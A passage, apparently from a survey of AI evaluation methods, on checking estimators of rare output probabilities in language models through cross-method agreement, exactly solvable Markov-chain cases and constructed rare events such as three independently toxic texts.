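The token "atten" in the earlier comparison is a similar case. The Markov chain method and importance sampling agreed to within about 1%, but both appear to have been 35% too low when compared with the reference. Their agreement may be a coincidence, because the Markov chain estimate was based on fewer than ten hits. But the two methods were also not fully independent, because Yang and colleagues guided both searches with the same score, the probability that the model gives the target token. If that score ranks some of the hits poorly, it would lead both methods away from them.

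Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they tend to err in opposite directions, as QLD and the importance sampling methods do on the standard testbeds. If QLD and ITGIS gave similar values for an output on a larger model, that would be better evidence than agreement between ITGIS and MHIS, two importance sampling methods. It would still be weaker evidence than 100 counted hits, because a count doesn't depend on searching in the right place.

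### Cases with a known answer

Researchers can also choose the model or the event so that the exact probability can be calculated. For a general language model, the probability of an event in a ten-token text is a sum over all possible texts, about 10⁴⁷ of them with GPT-2's vocabulary. For a simpler model, the sum can sometimes be computed without going through every text. Re and colleagues point out that dynamic programming, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller ones, gives exact averages for some simple grammars and automata when the quantity of interest breaks into additive parts.

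Take a model in which the next token depends only on the current one. Let h(u, s) be the probability that the target token t appears within the next s tokens when the current token is u. Then h(u, 0) = 0, and

h(u, s) = P(t | u) + Σ P(w | u) × h(w, s − 1), where the sum runs over all tokens w other than t.

If each token depends only on the one before it, a model with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens needs about 2.5 billion multiplications per step, so ten steps take seconds on an accelerator and give exact answers even at 10⁻¹⁵. This test can expose a faulty estimator, but an estimator that passes may still fail on a transformer, where the next token depends on everything before it. Dorman and colleagues decided against a fully solvable toy problem because they thought it would oversimplify and have little practical relevance. They compromised on a small working language model, so they had no exact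 answers in the tails.

Another option is to keep the real model and construct a rare event, for example by generating three texts separately from the same prompt and counting a hit only if all three are toxic. Since the texts are independent, the probability of a hit is the cube of the probability that one text is toxic. If that probability is 10⁻³, then 900,000 texts give an expected 900 toxic texts and a relative error of 3.3%. The probability of a hit is then 10⁻⁹, with a relative error of about 10%. Counting triples directly would take 10¹¹ triples to reach the same precision. The estimator being graded would have to treat the three texts as one long output, without using their independence.

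This makes it practical to compute a trustworthy reference probability for a rare event on a fairly large model. But the event is artificially rare, since it combines three common failures, and an estimator could do well on it by making each one somewhat more likely. A single failure that depends on an unusual chain of reasoning could be much harder to find. Yang and colleagues make a similar trade-off with their token events, which they chose because their structure allows independent checking. They describe constructing events that are realistic, rare and verifiable as a research topic of its own.
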